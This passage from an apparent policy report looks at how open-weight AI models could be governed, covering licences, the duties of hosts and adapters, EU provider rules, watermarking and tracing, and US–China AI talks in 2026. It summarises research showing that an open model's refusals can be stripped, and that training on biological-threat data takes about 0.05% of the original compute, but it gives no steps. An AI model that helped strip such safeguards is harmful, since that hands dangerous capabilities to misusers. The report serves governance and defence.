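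The study covers one site at one point in time, and it measures what the public can see. A restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a model's page.

Many popular models have no such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive licences, which generally allow any use. A developer can try to add conditions outside the licence. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model's download page records each user's acceptance of an acceptable use policy. But the licence lets people pass on copies, and someone who gets a copy elsewhere may never see that page.

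A sharing standard should rely less on use restrictions and more on information that honest people have little reason to remove. It could require anyone who releases a derivative model to name the original model and link to its safety report. The Apache 2.0 license already requires people who redistribute a work to keep certain notices, so this would fit existing practice.

### What others in the chain can do

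In April 2024, the Partnership on AI and GitHub held a workshop on how to divide responsibility for open models. The resulting list, Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, assigns 15 measures to developers, hosting services, application makers and those who adapt models. The essay *Responsibility follows control* suggests dividing responsibility by asking who could still have changed the outcome. The table applies that principle and adds cloud companies, which the Partnership does not list separately.

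| Who | What they control | What a standard could ask of them | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that offer downloads | Uploads, model pages and search results | Require a licence and a named parent model; review complaints; remove dangerous copies | They can't reach copies people have already downloaded |
| Companies that run open models for customers | Requests and answers | Filter and monitor use; verify customers who want risky functions | Customers can run the model themselves |
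| Cloud companies that rent out chips | Accounts and large orders | Verify who rents enough chips to retrain a frontier model | They usually can't see what customers run |
| People who adapt models | Their own changes | Repeat the safety tests; preserve or replace safeguards | Malicious adapters will refuse, and small ones may lack money |
| Makers of applications | Their users and the tools the model can reach | Add filters; report incidents | They control only their own products |

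A hosting site can review models after complaints or before upload. The Partnership on AI suggests that a review before upload could check a model's documentation and guidance for users. It warns that this could slow people who upload many versions as they work, and could turn the site from a neutral platform into a publisher. A standard could reduce both problems by requiring this review only for models near a withholding threshold. The site would check that the developer had published its safety summary 14 days earlier, as the specimen clause requires, without judging the model.

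Sites can warn or suspend uploaders, make a model harder to find in searches, and report severe cases to the authorities. These powers depend on user accounts, so they work better against people who upload models than against those who download them. They are also of limited use once copies have spread. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found an average of 2.4 repackaged versions of each model whose guardrails had been removed, so copies can remain available after a site deletes the original. Removal still makes the model harder for casual users to find, but a determined user can look on another site or a file-sharing network.

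A company that runs a model for customers has much more control, because it can see their requests. A standard could call for such companies to restore the kinds of filter that the developer lost by publishing the weights. Z.ai tries to get the largest hosting companies to do this through its GLM-5.3 licence. A cloud company that only rents out chips should have lighter duties. Inspecting everything its customers run would expose hospitals' records and companies' secrets, but checking the identity of anyone who rents thousands of chips would not.

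*The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further, proposing that commercial distributors of open-weight models be legally responsible for a proportionate share of foreseeable harm. Liability would give them a reason to check models before selling access, but it could also lead them to drop useful models from small developers. The law would therefore need to specify which checks are enough.

### When an adapter becomes a provider under EU law

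Under EU rules, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on the legal duties of its provider. Tse and colleagues explain that this happens when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rough indicator: the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

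Harmful changes can take far less. In the *Deep Ignorance* study, the longest attempts to teach a model about biological threats used about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. The model's size did not change, so the attack needed about

300 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

of the original computing power. That is roughly 600 times too little to meet the indicator. Removing a model's refusals usually takes even less.

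The one-third indicator is only guidance, and a regulator could still argue that a small change had significantly increased the risk. But someone who adapted a model and relied on that figure would expect to have no duties. A standard should also base duties on the effect of the change, at least for models near a withholding threshold. Anyone who deliberately removed such a model's safeguards and republished it would have to test the modified model and report its capabilities. Researchers who altered a model privately to study it would not have these duties.

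### Watermarks and tracing

A hosting site or regulator that finds a dangerous model may need to know where it came from. A program can easily identify an exact copy by calculating a short code from the file and comparing it with the original's. Changing a single weight changes the code, so identifying altered copies requires other methods.

One method compares a model's weights with those of known models to infer which one it descends from. Another places a hidden pattern, or watermark, in the weights before release to make later versions recognisable. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that they still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards.

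A watermark can also be a pattern in a model's outputs. The Partnership on AI found in 2024 that robust methods for watermarking text did not exist. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also leave out the step that adds the watermark.

Distillation is harder to trace, because the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights. In *Output derivatives clause*, Duan (2025) withdrew a draft licence meant to cover distilled models, partly because nobody could reliably verify that distillation had happened. A revised draft, presented by Duan (2026), required the makers of such models to disclose their source, a rule that depends on their honesty. Duan also mentioned a related case in which the software company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without saying so.

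Even accurate tracing can overwhelm a large site with false alarms. Suppose Hugging Face scanned the 2.14 million repositories in Xu and colleagues' study for 1,000 altered copies of a dangerous model. If the scan found 90% of the copies and wrongly flagged 1% of other models, it would produce 900 correct flags and about 21,400 false ones, so only 4% of the flags would be correct. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, about 81% would be correct. Sites should therefore use these methods to choose models for closer inspection, not to delete them automatically.

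Tracing identifies the model but not the person who ran it. It can help a hosting site remove copies or help a developer show that a rival broke its licence, but it cannot find copies on private machines.

### Where Chinese and Western policies overlap

A standard that only Western developers followed would leave out the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. The two groups already make many of the same promises. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Seoul commitments with a set that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. In both, sometimes in identical words, companies promised to search for dangerous behaviour in their models, disclose the models' abilities and limits, and set up internal safety teams.

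The Seoul commitments differed mainly in centring on red lines and what companies would do if a model crossed them. The Chinese commitments covered data security in more detail and included a line on safety measures for open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to encourage AI. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit.

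That difference has since narrowed. DeepSeek's 2026 policy includes red lines, and its four risk areas closely match those in the EU's Code of Practice. But companies that agree on the dangers may still disagree on how much risk to accept. Several Western developers compare models with human experts, while DeepSeek also compares them with other models, so the same model could pass under one policy and fail under another.

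Singer sees reason to expect more than promises from the Chinese side because the industry alliance behind the commitments has close links to a government ministry, and the alliance's earlier recommendations formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States have begun joint testing, which they could extend to include China. The three countries' institutes could each run the same hacking tests on a model already public, such as GLM-5.3, and compare the results. None of them would have to share an unreleased model or secret information about weapons. If the results agreed, developers in all three countries would have a test they could trust when checking a model before release.

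### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, a Chinese spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the governments held the first round in September.

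The written commitments followed President Xi's visit to Washington later that month. The White House and the Chinese State Council published separate, nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two governments established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions model weights, limits what developers may release or defines an incident.

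According to China's account of the September talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement Bessent described concerns how armed forces use AI, which is a separate question from who may download a model.

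The two leaders also disagreed publicly about wider rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Roytburg adds that Beijing is using open-source AI to win over other countries, which gives China a diplomatic reason to resist broad limits on open release.

A narrow agreement is more realistic. Each government could promise to notify the other before a developer in its country published a model above an agreed threshold for hacking or biological weapons. Neither country would have to give up open models. The planned incident channel could carry the notice, along with any test results. Institutes can sometimes produce evidence before a release, as AISI and CAISI showed with Kimi K3. At the repair rate assumed above, 30 days' notice would give maintainers time to fix half of the known software flaws.
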